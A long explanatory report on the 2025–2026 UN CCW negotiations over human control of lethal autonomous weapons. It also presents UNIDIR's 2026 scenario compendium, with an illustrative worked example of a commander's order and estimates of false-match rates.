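The draft's general requirement is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. Delegations had not settled what "context-appropriate" meant. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists questions that the chair put to them in 2025. He asked whether people must always exercise control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether they can sometimes exercise it indirectly, before the weapon starts doing so. He also asked which features of the context should determine how much control is needed and when.

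In response, the December draft lists five measures, A to E, that states "should" take, "inter alia" (among other things). Suppose a commander has six munitions that can search a wooded valley for rocket launchers, and scouts have counted four launchers there.

Measure A calls for a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. The commander would have to find out what the software identifies as a launcher and whether it might mistake a timber lorry for one. The measure also calls for "due regard" for ethical considerations but names none. It doesn't specify when the assessment must take place, so the commander could make it before launch.

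Measure B is the most practical of the five. The people responsible must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The commander might limit the attack to rocket launchers, 25 minutes, eight square kilometres and four strikes. The limit on strikes is easy to overlook, but without it two munitions could keep searching after the other four had destroyed the launchers, and anything they then hit would be wreckage or something the scouts had not seen.

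The draft gives no values for these limits. Another commander could set them at six hours and 200 square kilometres and would still have specified every limit. An inspector who objected would have to show that nobody could "adequately" anticipate the effects of such a search, which is much harder than showing that a limit is missing.

Under measure C, the weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including through learning during the mission. If the valley turned out to be empty, the munitions could not move to the next one by themselves, and the software could not learn from experience to treat anything under camouflage netting as a probable launcher. Measure C would also forbid a weapon from making the unapproved detour that Hepworth and colleagues allowed their imaginary ambulance, if the change was significant. The draft leaves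 open whether 7 per cent would be significant.

Measure D requires that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, so a munition without a radio link meets this requirement if it destroys itself after 25 minutes. Self-destruction protects a farmer who walks through the valley the next day, but not a family that drives into it ten minutes after launch. In 2019, ICRAC proposed that people must be able to suspend or abort every attack, a condition that would exclude such a munition.

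Measure E would keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter" and restrict its use to "military objects". The perimeter adds little to the limit on area in measure B. The restriction to objects adds more, because on a plain reading these weapons could no longer target people. It is less clear whether a civilian lorry that an army has requisitioned is a military object. The ICRC cites measure E as an example of a limit to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. On the ICRC's reading, the munitions could attack the launchers but not a requisitioned lorry that supplies them.

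The commander could complete nearly all of this before launch. Only the option of a human stop in measure D involves human action after launch, and self-destruction can replace it. The draft therefore allowed the indirect control in the chair's question unless the context called for more, without specifying which contexts did.

### The drafts of June and July 2026

When the Group met in March 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling for a legally binding instrument by the end of the year. According to Al-Monitor (2026), In den Bosch said this deadline would realistically be missed, and that the difficulty of agreeing even on non-binding elements showed how hard progress was.

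According to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, he circulated another rolling text on 5 June and a draft of the Group's final report on 7 July. In the July draft the elements became paragraphs 25 to 46, with the measures on human control in paragraph 36. There were now four measures, (a) to (d), and the restriction to military objectives was gone.

The July draft was more demanding in another respect. The December version had called on states to test their weapons and to ensure that commanders and operators understood what the weapons could and could not do. The July version added that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets should be adequately predictable and reliable. It also called for traceability and explainability, which roughly mean that investigators can reconstruct what a system did and that people can understand why. With these additions,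 a commander who had to predict a munition's effects could expect engineers to have designed it to make that possible.

The ICRC approved of most of this. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July elements "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. It asked states to keep the level of detail in the four measures, which the ICRC regarded as practical operational guidance. It also proposed two rules.

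The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that people set off by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. This wording closely resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The second would bring back the restriction to military objectives by nature.

The ICRC supports the first rule by arguing that it can hardly imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violating the law, including the rule against denying quarter, which forbids killing enemies who surrender. It also expects that police and security services might acquire the weapons. Human rights law permits force in policing only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, which requires judging one person's behaviour at one moment. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026)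 reports that the United Nations human rights office also worried about criminals and armed groups getting the weapons.

The reason for the second rule is that a requisitioned civilian vehicle, unlike a tank, may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

Both rules would have military disadvantages. An army could not send a searching munition after requisitioned lorries, even if the enemy moved most of its ammunition in them. Someone would have to select each lorry. The first rule would protect wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. A state might object that some battlefields contain no civilians, but wounded and surrendering soldiers are found there too. The ICRC accepted that negotiations could begin without either rule but insisted that any eventual treaty would need both. It warned that without additions the text would merely restate existing law.

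### The last week of talks

The Group's last session began on 31 August. On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair presented a revised draft. The United Nations' transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records his explanation.

The chair deleted a paragraph that had been in the text since December. It provided that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations had rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair thought "should" would be worse because it might make existing obligations look optional. He suggested that future negotiations could take the paragraph up again. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the deletion, but none of them threatened to block the report over it.

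This problem came from the Group's mandate, which left the legal nature of the text open. No verb suited a duty that some states consider binding and others do not. The paragraph was therefore dropped without any government having to defend making unlawful weapons.

The chair made a smaller change to the life-cycle measures. He explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so states should instead ensure that the weapon "can be understood". A ministry could satisfy the new wording with a clear manual, whereas the old wording would also have required it to check that operators had learned what the manual said. In the second Patriot loss in 2003, the automatic mode involved was one people could understand, but the tactical director did not have it in mind.

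The revised draft also changed the threshold for changing mission parameters. It used the word "material" throughout, because the chair found terms such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous. A material change is presumably one that would matter to the person who approved the mission. This test is slightly better because a commander can ask whether the attack would still have gone ahead with the new parameters, though two commanders could still answer differently.

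Delegates also argued about the change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". An army could argue that a munition is under control because its software keeps it inside the search area. Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended that the text link "human" to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the older phrase but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

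Most governments that spoke on 3 September were ready to stop revising the draft. South Korea said the Group had reached its destination, and France and Canada could accept the text as it stood. Switzerland called it the minimum substantive basis for moving forward and warned that any further deletion could endanger the whole package. Belgium said that "the only way to build from here is up". Russia wanted more fine-tuning and said it had not yet had time to study the new wording.

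The Group adopted the report by consensus the following night. The official date is Friday 4 September because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline. Human Rights Watch says the talks ended in the early hours of Saturday. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement before the text was public.

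The table traces the main provisions. Its entries for the adopted report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) are based on Türkiye's statement shortly before adoption, the chair's summary the following week and Human Rights Watch's account.

| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Adopted report, as participants and observers describe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requirement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Kept | Reworded | Kept, as "control and human judgment" |
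| A: chain of command and legal assessment by a human | Included, with regard for ethics | Kept | Chain of command kept | Reference to ethics removed |
| B: limits on targets, duration, area and engagements | Included | Kept | Aligned with the Group's 2023 report | Probably kept |
| C: mission parameters | No "significant" change without a human | Kept | Threshold is a "material" change | Kept, in 36D |
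| D: deactivation or self-destruction | Included | Kept | Kept | Probably kept |
| E: perimeter and military objects only | Included | Restriction to military objectives removed | – | – |
| No making or transferring of unlawful weapons | Included | Kept | Removed | – |
| Capabilities and effects | Commanders and operators understand them | Kept | They "can be understood" | They "can be understood" |
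| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | Added | Kept, with clarifications | Removed |
| Law that applies | International law, in particular IHL | Kept | Aligned with the convention's preamble | IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch |

The entries for measures B and D are marked "probably" because the chair confirmed in his summary that the report specifies how people exercise control and lists measures for doing so, but he did not go through the measures. Neither he nor Türkiye used the phrase "context-appropriate" when describing the adopted requirement, though they may have been shortening it. Paragraph numbers are a poor guide to what was adopted. The measures were in paragraph 36 in July and partly in 37 in the automatic transcript of 3 September, and Türkiye cited 36D a day later.

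### What the final cuts would change in practice

Losing the reference to ethics would make little difference to the commander in the valley, because measure A did not specify which ethical considerations to respect. The four technical terms are a greater loss. The chair defended them on Thursday as very important to many delegations, but they were gone from the draft by Saturday morning.

The July draft prohibited any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC valued the four terms because they complemented that prohibition. Without them, the commander still has to foresee what the munitions will do, but the text no longer expressly calls on anyone to supply predictable munitions. An engineer could deliver a weapon that works well on average but whose mistakes cannot be explained, and leave the commander to decide whether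 to risk using it.

Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version removes references to design and development. This matters particularly for deactivation, because a commander cannot call off a munition built without a receiver. The text still has some bearing on engineers, since paragraph 37 deals with legal reviews and the chair's summary mentions measures at various stages of a weapon's life.

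The change in the applicable law is harder to assess because descriptions of it differ. Human Rights Watch understands the report to cover only humanitarian law. The chair's summary, in the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which many lawyers hold includes human rights law. The two readings would rarely lead to different decisions about an attack on rocket launchers, but they could if an occupying army used an autonomous weapon at a checkpoint, where its soldiers act more like police.

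### What governments thought they had agreed to

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened provisions that had wide support. The following week, Austria told a preparatory meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations. It blamed fundamental last-minute changes proposed by "a few delegations", which it did not name.

The United States described its aims more mildly. On 3 September its delegate said the draft seemed to provide a robust enough basis for further talks and to deal well with both prohibitions and regulation. The delegate said the remaining work concerned the law, adding that "for us, this is really a technical exercise". Anything presented as a legal principle had to be "stated correctly and accurately", and the text had to make clear when something was not law. The chair, himself a lawyer, agreed that the Group had to get the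 law right, but added in French that it should not be too zealous.

The American concern is legitimate, because a consensus report that described one treaty's rules as binding on all states could later be quoted against governments that never joined that treaty. But this does not explain why the four technical terms had to be removed. The December draft had listed its life-cycle measures as steps states should take "in addition to their legal obligations", and the Group could have put predictability and explainability under the same heading. Some governments may have feared that "explainable" would become a standard that weapons based on neural networks could not meet. The public record of the session does not show whether this was the reason.

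At the preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important for complying with the law, but said that its "specific forms and methods" should be left to states. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harmful effects of war. Russia had nonetheless joined the consensus on a report that lists forms of control. If the adopted measures are still things states "should" do "inter alia", as they were in December, joining the consensus is compatible with Russia's position, because a government can treat the list as suggestions.

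Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. As the Russian position implies, a navy and an infantry brigade need different limits. Measure B already allowed for this by leaving the values to each state. If governments could also choose the kinds of limit, no other state could show from the text that one of them had chosen wrongly.

Türkiye set out its reading in the most detail, hours before the adoption, and asked for it to go on the record. It holds that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. It also holds that paragraph 36D, on mission parameters, does not prevent autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a human has already authorised. Türkiye regards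 paragraph 25 as only descriptive and opposes using the elements as a step towards a binding instrument.

Türkiye's position on constant control is well supported. None of the December measures required it, and a commander who set tight limits could comply without watching the munition at all. Self-protection is more difficult because it can mean turning away from incoming fire, which is navigation, or shooting back, which is engaging a target. If the human who authorised "self-protection" was thinking only of evasion, 36D ought to forbid the shot. Türkiye's statement does not distinguish the two cases, but a mission order would have to.

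### The votes and the Review Conference

By early September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Of these, 70 were among the convention's 128 parties, or 55 per cent. The convention decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough to start negotiations.

In October, 163 of the United Nations' 193 members supported a resolution calling for negotiations in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Since at most 30 members did not support it, more than 90 of the convention's parties must have done so. The vote put pressure on the Review Conference, but the committee could not instruct the conference, and the full Assembly votes separately on what its committees approve.

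The conference opened on 16 November. The Group had recommended that it endorse the set of elements and decide, by consensus, how the work should continue. Human Rights Watch had explained beforehand that it, Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Austria had argued in September that another discussion mandate would not resolve anything the Group had failed to resolve in its last week. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed opening negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

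The proposal failed. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that the conference cancelled several formal meetings early in the week because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and that the final talks ran past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The parties gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak, the conference president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate.

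Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the way to a binding instrument was "still open; it's not closed". She was disappointed that procedural disputes had left the conference no chance to review how states carry out the existing convention. Anews reports that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. CNA quoted harsher critics, including Max Tegmark, a physicist and machine-learning researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, who complained that states had agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year".

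The new mandate goes further than the old one in one respect, because the Group must now produce an instrument rather than collect elements, so it will have to choose between "shall" and "should". But while the instrument's legal form stays open, the drafters face the same difficulty that lost them the paragraph on unlawful weapons. The Group would also need consensus to bring back measure E or to add the ban on targeting people, which the ICRC requested again in November.

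## The United Nations scenario compendium of 2026, with a worked example

Under the Geneva drafts, commanders should limit a weapon's search area, how long it operates and the number of engagements, but each state chooses the values. In mid-2026 UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, published exercises that officials can use to practise choosing these values. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis*, by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, describes 43 imaginary military operations that could involve an autonomous weapon. It lists legal questions about each one for the reader to answer.

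### States that disagree about the law still want measures

The idea came out of two UNIDIR studies published in 2025. One was a literature review by Netta Goussac and Magdalena Pacholska. For the other, UNIDIR gathered government experts and scholars in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore between November 2024 and February 2025. Afina's *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2025) reports what they said without naming the speakers.

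They disagreed, as at the 2017 session in Geneva, about whether autonomous weapons can be lawful at all. Some took a middle position, wanting a treaty that reaffirmed existing prohibitions but thinking that some of these weapons might help armies comply with the law. Part of the disagreement predates autonomous weapons. For example, lawyers have long argued about when a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection from attack.

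Most states nevertheless wanted to develop concrete measures for complying with the law. Afina found this both among states that thought existing law sufficient and among supporters of a ban, who added that the measures must not weaken their case for a treaty. Participants were generally more comfortable discussing how to carry out the law than trying to agree on what it means. This supports the argument that governments can agree on a practice without agreeing on the reason for it, but the support is limited because participants spoke off the record and committed no government, and states that want measures in general may still reject a particular one.

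Participants discussed some specific measures. Before an attack, a commander would ask why the operation needs autonomy and set limits on time and area, for instance with an electronic boundary. During the attack, someone would keep checking whether circumstances had changed and be able to suspend or cancel the attack. If investigators suspected a breach of the law, the army would stop using the weapon until they had finished. Participants also pointed out that herders in some regions carry guns to protect their animals, so software trained on data from elsewhere might mistake them for fighters.

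States saw a tension between a general text that many governments would support and a detailed one that fewer would. Many states wanted to pursue both at once. Scenarios are one way to work on the detail without first negotiating a text. Participants in all four regions found the scenario exercises useful, and diplomats particularly liked hearing how military officers approached the same problem.

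### How UNIDIR made the scenarios

Between September 2025 and January 2026, UNIDIR consulted military, legal, technical and academic experts in separate groups for land, sea and air. The experts included Hepworth and Assaad, who proposed "meaningful human command", and Watts, who studied air defence with Bode. The groups first listed the kinds of operation that can involve force, including those in which no one would expect to use an autonomous weapon. They then agreed on a template, developed the scenarios, tested a sample and reviewed the full set.

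The compendium has 15 scenarios on land, 15 at sea and 13 in the air. In 29 of them, two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, are at war, and both have autonomous weapons. Alpha has better technology and Beta has larger forces. In the other 14, Alpha fights a rebel organisation called the Delta Armed Group. The targets include trenches in mountains hours from the nearest settlement, positions around a hydroelectric dam where civilians still work, and a rebel commander travelling in a civilian vehicle.

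Each scenario starts from a military problem and presents an autonomous weapon as only one possible way to solve it. Persi Paoli and colleagues do not assume that using one would be necessary, feasible or lawful. This makes the exercise more useful than a general discussion of autonomy for commanders, who have to choose between weapons.

### What each scenario contains

The template has six parts. A header gives the type of conflict, operation and place. A short narrative leads up to the moment before a force attacks. The mission and its targets follow, and then a table lists ways to use an autonomous weapon and the main risks of each.

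The fifth part lists variables, such as the reliability of intelligence, the presence of civilians, the weather and electronic interference. Each variable has a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. The facilitator can start with simple conditions and make them harder one at a time, while participants check whether their earlier conclusions still hold.

The last part consists of legal questions. Some concern the machine, such as whether it can recognise a wounded soldier and whether engineers have tested it in fog. Others concern the people, such as what a commander needs to know before deploying it. Participants also have to consider whether a human, the weapon or both would assess proportionality, and whether the law requires a human to do it.

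The scenarios deliberately leave out particular weapons, military doctrine and rules of engagement, so each state can add its own and keep secrets out of the shared version. Participants should label whatever they add. They can start with a weapon they own and ask whether they could use it lawfully, or start with the mission and work out what a lawful weapon would need, such as a more accurate sensor or a way for people to override it.

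UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026), which announced the compendium, says that the international talks are still highly abstract and that the compendium "does not provide answers". Persi Paoli and colleagues leave all legal conclusions to users and forbid facilitators from steering participants towards one. A government that would reject a UN institute's reading of the law can therefore still use the scenarios. Persi Paoli and colleagues expect the scenarios to be especially useful to states with little capacity to model such situations themselves.

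### Armoured vehicles near a border

AIR-303, one of the air scenarios, suits a worked example because a weapon could search a wide area for vehicles. Alpha's surveillance has found Beta's forces gathering along 30 to 40 kilometres of a mountainous border. Armoured vehicles are along treelines and in farm fields, artillery is on higher ground, and some command posts are next to civilian buildings. People still live in nearby hamlets, and military supplies pass through several villages. Alpha believes that Beta is about to launch an offensive and that its forces may soon scatter or move under cover.

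Persi Paoli and colleagues list four possible uses for an autonomous weapon here: striking the assembled forces, attacking command posts, disabling mobile air defences, or watching the area for longer and attacking when a target is exposed. The example below uses the first option and starts with reliable intelligence, clear weather and little electronic interference.

The weapon, the order and all the numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the compendium. Suppose Alpha has munitions that each carry a single warhead, a camera, and software that recognises one model of tank and one model of self-propelled gun. Each munition searches an area and dives at the first match. An operator can watch its video and abort the dive. Scouts have counted six of these armoured vehicles in a two-by-two-kilometre block.

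### Estimating the number of mistakes

Suppose there are 5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and a 1 per cent chance that the software mistakes any one of them for a target. The expected number of false matches is:

expected false matches = density × area × error rate

For the block of 4 square kilometres, this gives 5 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.2 false matches per search, or one in every five searches. For an area of 100 square kilometres, it gives 5 × 100 × 0.01 = 5 false matches per search. An area of that size is plausible here, since a strip three kilometres deep along the whole stretch of border would cover 90 to 120 square kilometres.

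False matches also have to be compared with real ones. If the software recognises all six armoured vehicles in the small block, about 3 per cent of its matches will be false (0.2 out of 6.2). If the large area contains only the same six, the figure rises to 45 per cent (5 out of 11). The software is equally accurate in both cases, but in the large area it examines 500 civilian vehicles instead of 20.

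The formula relies on several assumptions:

- The density is the average for the area the weapon actually searches. A market town inside the boundary would raise it.
- The weapon examines every civilian vehicle in the area once.
- No vehicles enter or leave during the search.
- The error rate holds for local vehicles in the actual weather and terrain.

The third assumption fails if a road crosses the block. If 60 civilian vehicles an hour drove in, the weapon would examine 20 extra vehicles in twenty minutes, and the expected number of false matches would double to 0.4. In six hours it would examine 360 extra vehicles, and the expected number would rise to 3.8. The order therefore needs a time limit as well as a boundary.

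Repeated passes can also add mistakes. If the software looked at each of the original 20 vehicles ten times, with a fresh 1 per cent chance of error each time, the expected number of vehicles it mistook at least once would be about 1.9. The true figure would be lower, because the software would probably make the same mistake about the same odd-looking tractor on every pass. Even so, a commander should ask whether the 1 per cent applies to each vehicle or each look.

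The formula leaves out people standing next to a real tank, and tank crews who are trying to surrender. It also cannot determine whether the attack is proportionate.

### The commander's order

An order for the small block might look like this:

| Subject | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Targets | Only the two named models of tank and self-propelled gun. No lorries, troops or command posts, and nothing within 200 metres of a building. |
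| Area | The block of two by two kilometres where scouts counted six vehicles. The munitions must not search outside it. |
| Duration | 20 minutes from when the first munition enters the block. No launch if the scouts' last report is more than 15 minutes old. |
| Number of strikes | At most six, one for each vehicle the scouts counted. A seventh requires a new order. |
| Supervision | One operator per munition, watching live video. The munition must show the operator its match for at least 15 seconds before diving. |
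| Abort | The operator aborts if the target is doubtful, if its crew is surrendering, or if a civilian is within 150 metres. A munition that loses its link or runs out of time must break off, fly to a field that scouts have confirmed is empty, and destroy itself. |

The order is narrower than the scenario, which also lists troops and command posts as targets. It leaves command posts to another weapon because the camera can't show who is inside the civilian buildings next to them. It also leaves out troops, so the software does not have to identify from a picture whether a person is a soldier.

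Another commander might choose 10 minutes or 300 metres, but would have to justify the figure to anyone who later compared the order with the flight log.

The limit of six strikes caps the damage but doesn't make each strike more likely to hit the right vehicle. If six munitions searched the area of 100 square kilometres and struck matches in random order, with no operator correcting them, an average of 2.7 strikes would hit civilian vehicles. In the small block, the average would be about 0.2. A commander therefore cannot make up for a large search area by launching fewer munitions.

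### Civilians arrive

In the adverse version of the civilian variable, civilian and military vehicles mix on the roads around the villages. If families leaving their homes raise the density from 5 to 50 vehicles per square kilometre, the expected number of false matches in the block rises from 0.2 to 2.

To get back to 0.2, the commander would have to change the instruction on area and reduce the block to 0.4 square kilometres, a square with sides of about 630 metres. The smaller block may contain few of the six armoured vehicles, so the limit on strikes should fall too.

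Even then, the attack may not be possible. A circle with a radius of 150 metres covers about 0.07 square kilometres. At the new density it would contain an average of 3.5 civilian vehicles, compared with 0.35 before, so under the order operators would have to abort nearly every dive. Reducing the abort distance to 50 metres would allow more dives but put civilians at risk, because the munition's blast is as large as before. It would be better to wait until the families have passed or find another way to delay the offensive.

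### The enemy jams the link

The scenario's adverse version of electronic interference includes disrupted data links. Under the order, a munition that loses its link breaks off, so jamming would stop the attack without making it more dangerous. To attack despite the jamming, Alpha has to replace the supervision instruction and the part of the abort instruction that relies on an operator.

If the commander reduces the area to one square kilometre and the duration to five minutes, and has scouts watch the area until launch, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.05. But if a farmer drives up to a tank after launch, or its crew climbs out with their hands up, nobody can call off the munition.

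Whether the new order is acceptable depends on which approach the state follows. The order could meet the December 2025 Geneva draft, which accepts self-destruction as a substitute for a person's ability to stop the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues would probably object because these tanks have people inside. The ICRC would ask whether a weapon that someone can still control, such as artillery with a human observer, could do the job instead.

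### The target is a ship at sea

If the target is a warship, the exercise moves from this scenario to the naval part of the compendium. Suppose the open sea has one civilian ship per 100 square kilometres and the error rate is still 1 per cent. A search of 400 square kilometres would examine four civilian ships, and the expected number of false matches would be 0.04. That is a fifth of the number expected for the block on land, although the area is a hundred times larger.

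The limit on area can therefore be much looser, but the instruction on targets has to be rewritten. It should name a class of warship and exclude merchant and hospital ships. The compendium's fictional sea has a busy shipping lane that neutral vessels use regularly, so the search area should also avoid it. The commander's lawyers would need to check the additional rules of naval warfare, including those on neutral ships and blockades.

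A low number of false matches can also mislead at sea. If a civilian vehicle on land carries two people, 0.2 false matches put an average of 0.4 people in danger. If one of the four ships is a ferry carrying 500 people, its 1 per cent chance of being mistaken for a warship puts an average of five people in danger. The commander should find out where the ferries are before relying on the average.

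The limit on strikes should also require an operator to reassess the ship after one hit before allowing a second, because humanitarian law protects shipwrecked sailors. A munition that identifies warships only by their outline might strike one whose crew is already getting into the lifeboats.

### What scenarios cannot settle

Participants can work through all of this carefully and still disagree about whether 0.2 false matches is acceptable. One military staff might refuse to launch until the number is lower. Another might accept 5 false matches because it expects Beta's offensive to kill hundreds of civilians. Both would have completed the exercise, and the scenario gives the facilitator no basis for choosing between them.

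The results also depend on participants' assumptions. A state that assumes an error rate of 0.1 per cent would expect only 0.5 false matches across 100 square kilometres, instead of 5. If the state labels this rate as an assumption, others can see where the difference comes from, but only tests of the weapon in realistic conditions can show whether the rate is correct.

The narratives may also influence the answers. Under the template, each one leads to an imminent use of force, and in many of them, including AIR-303, the opportunity to attack is about to pass. Commanders do face such pressure, but it may lead participants to ask how they can use the weapon lawfully before asking whether they should use it. In the adverse version of time pressure in one scenario about a mountain convoy, the trucks are entering a valley where stopping them is infeasible "unless conducted with autonomous systems".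 As safeguards, participants also have to justify choosing an autonomous weapon, and the facilitator can remove the time pressure.

Results will be hard to compare if participants describe them too loosely. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest discussing levels of control in terms of a human in, on or out of the loop. Two groups could then both report that a human was "on the loop" even if one operator had 15 seconds to stop an attack and the other had two seconds. Comparing the groups' written orders would reveal the difference.

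In July 2026 UNIDIR announced briefings, training, workshops and a digital version of the compendium with more ways to change the scenarios. If several governments wrote orders for the same scenario and shared them, they might find that one government had allowed a search of 4 square kilometres and another had allowed 100. The facilitator could ask both to explain their choices but would have no authority to make either change its order.
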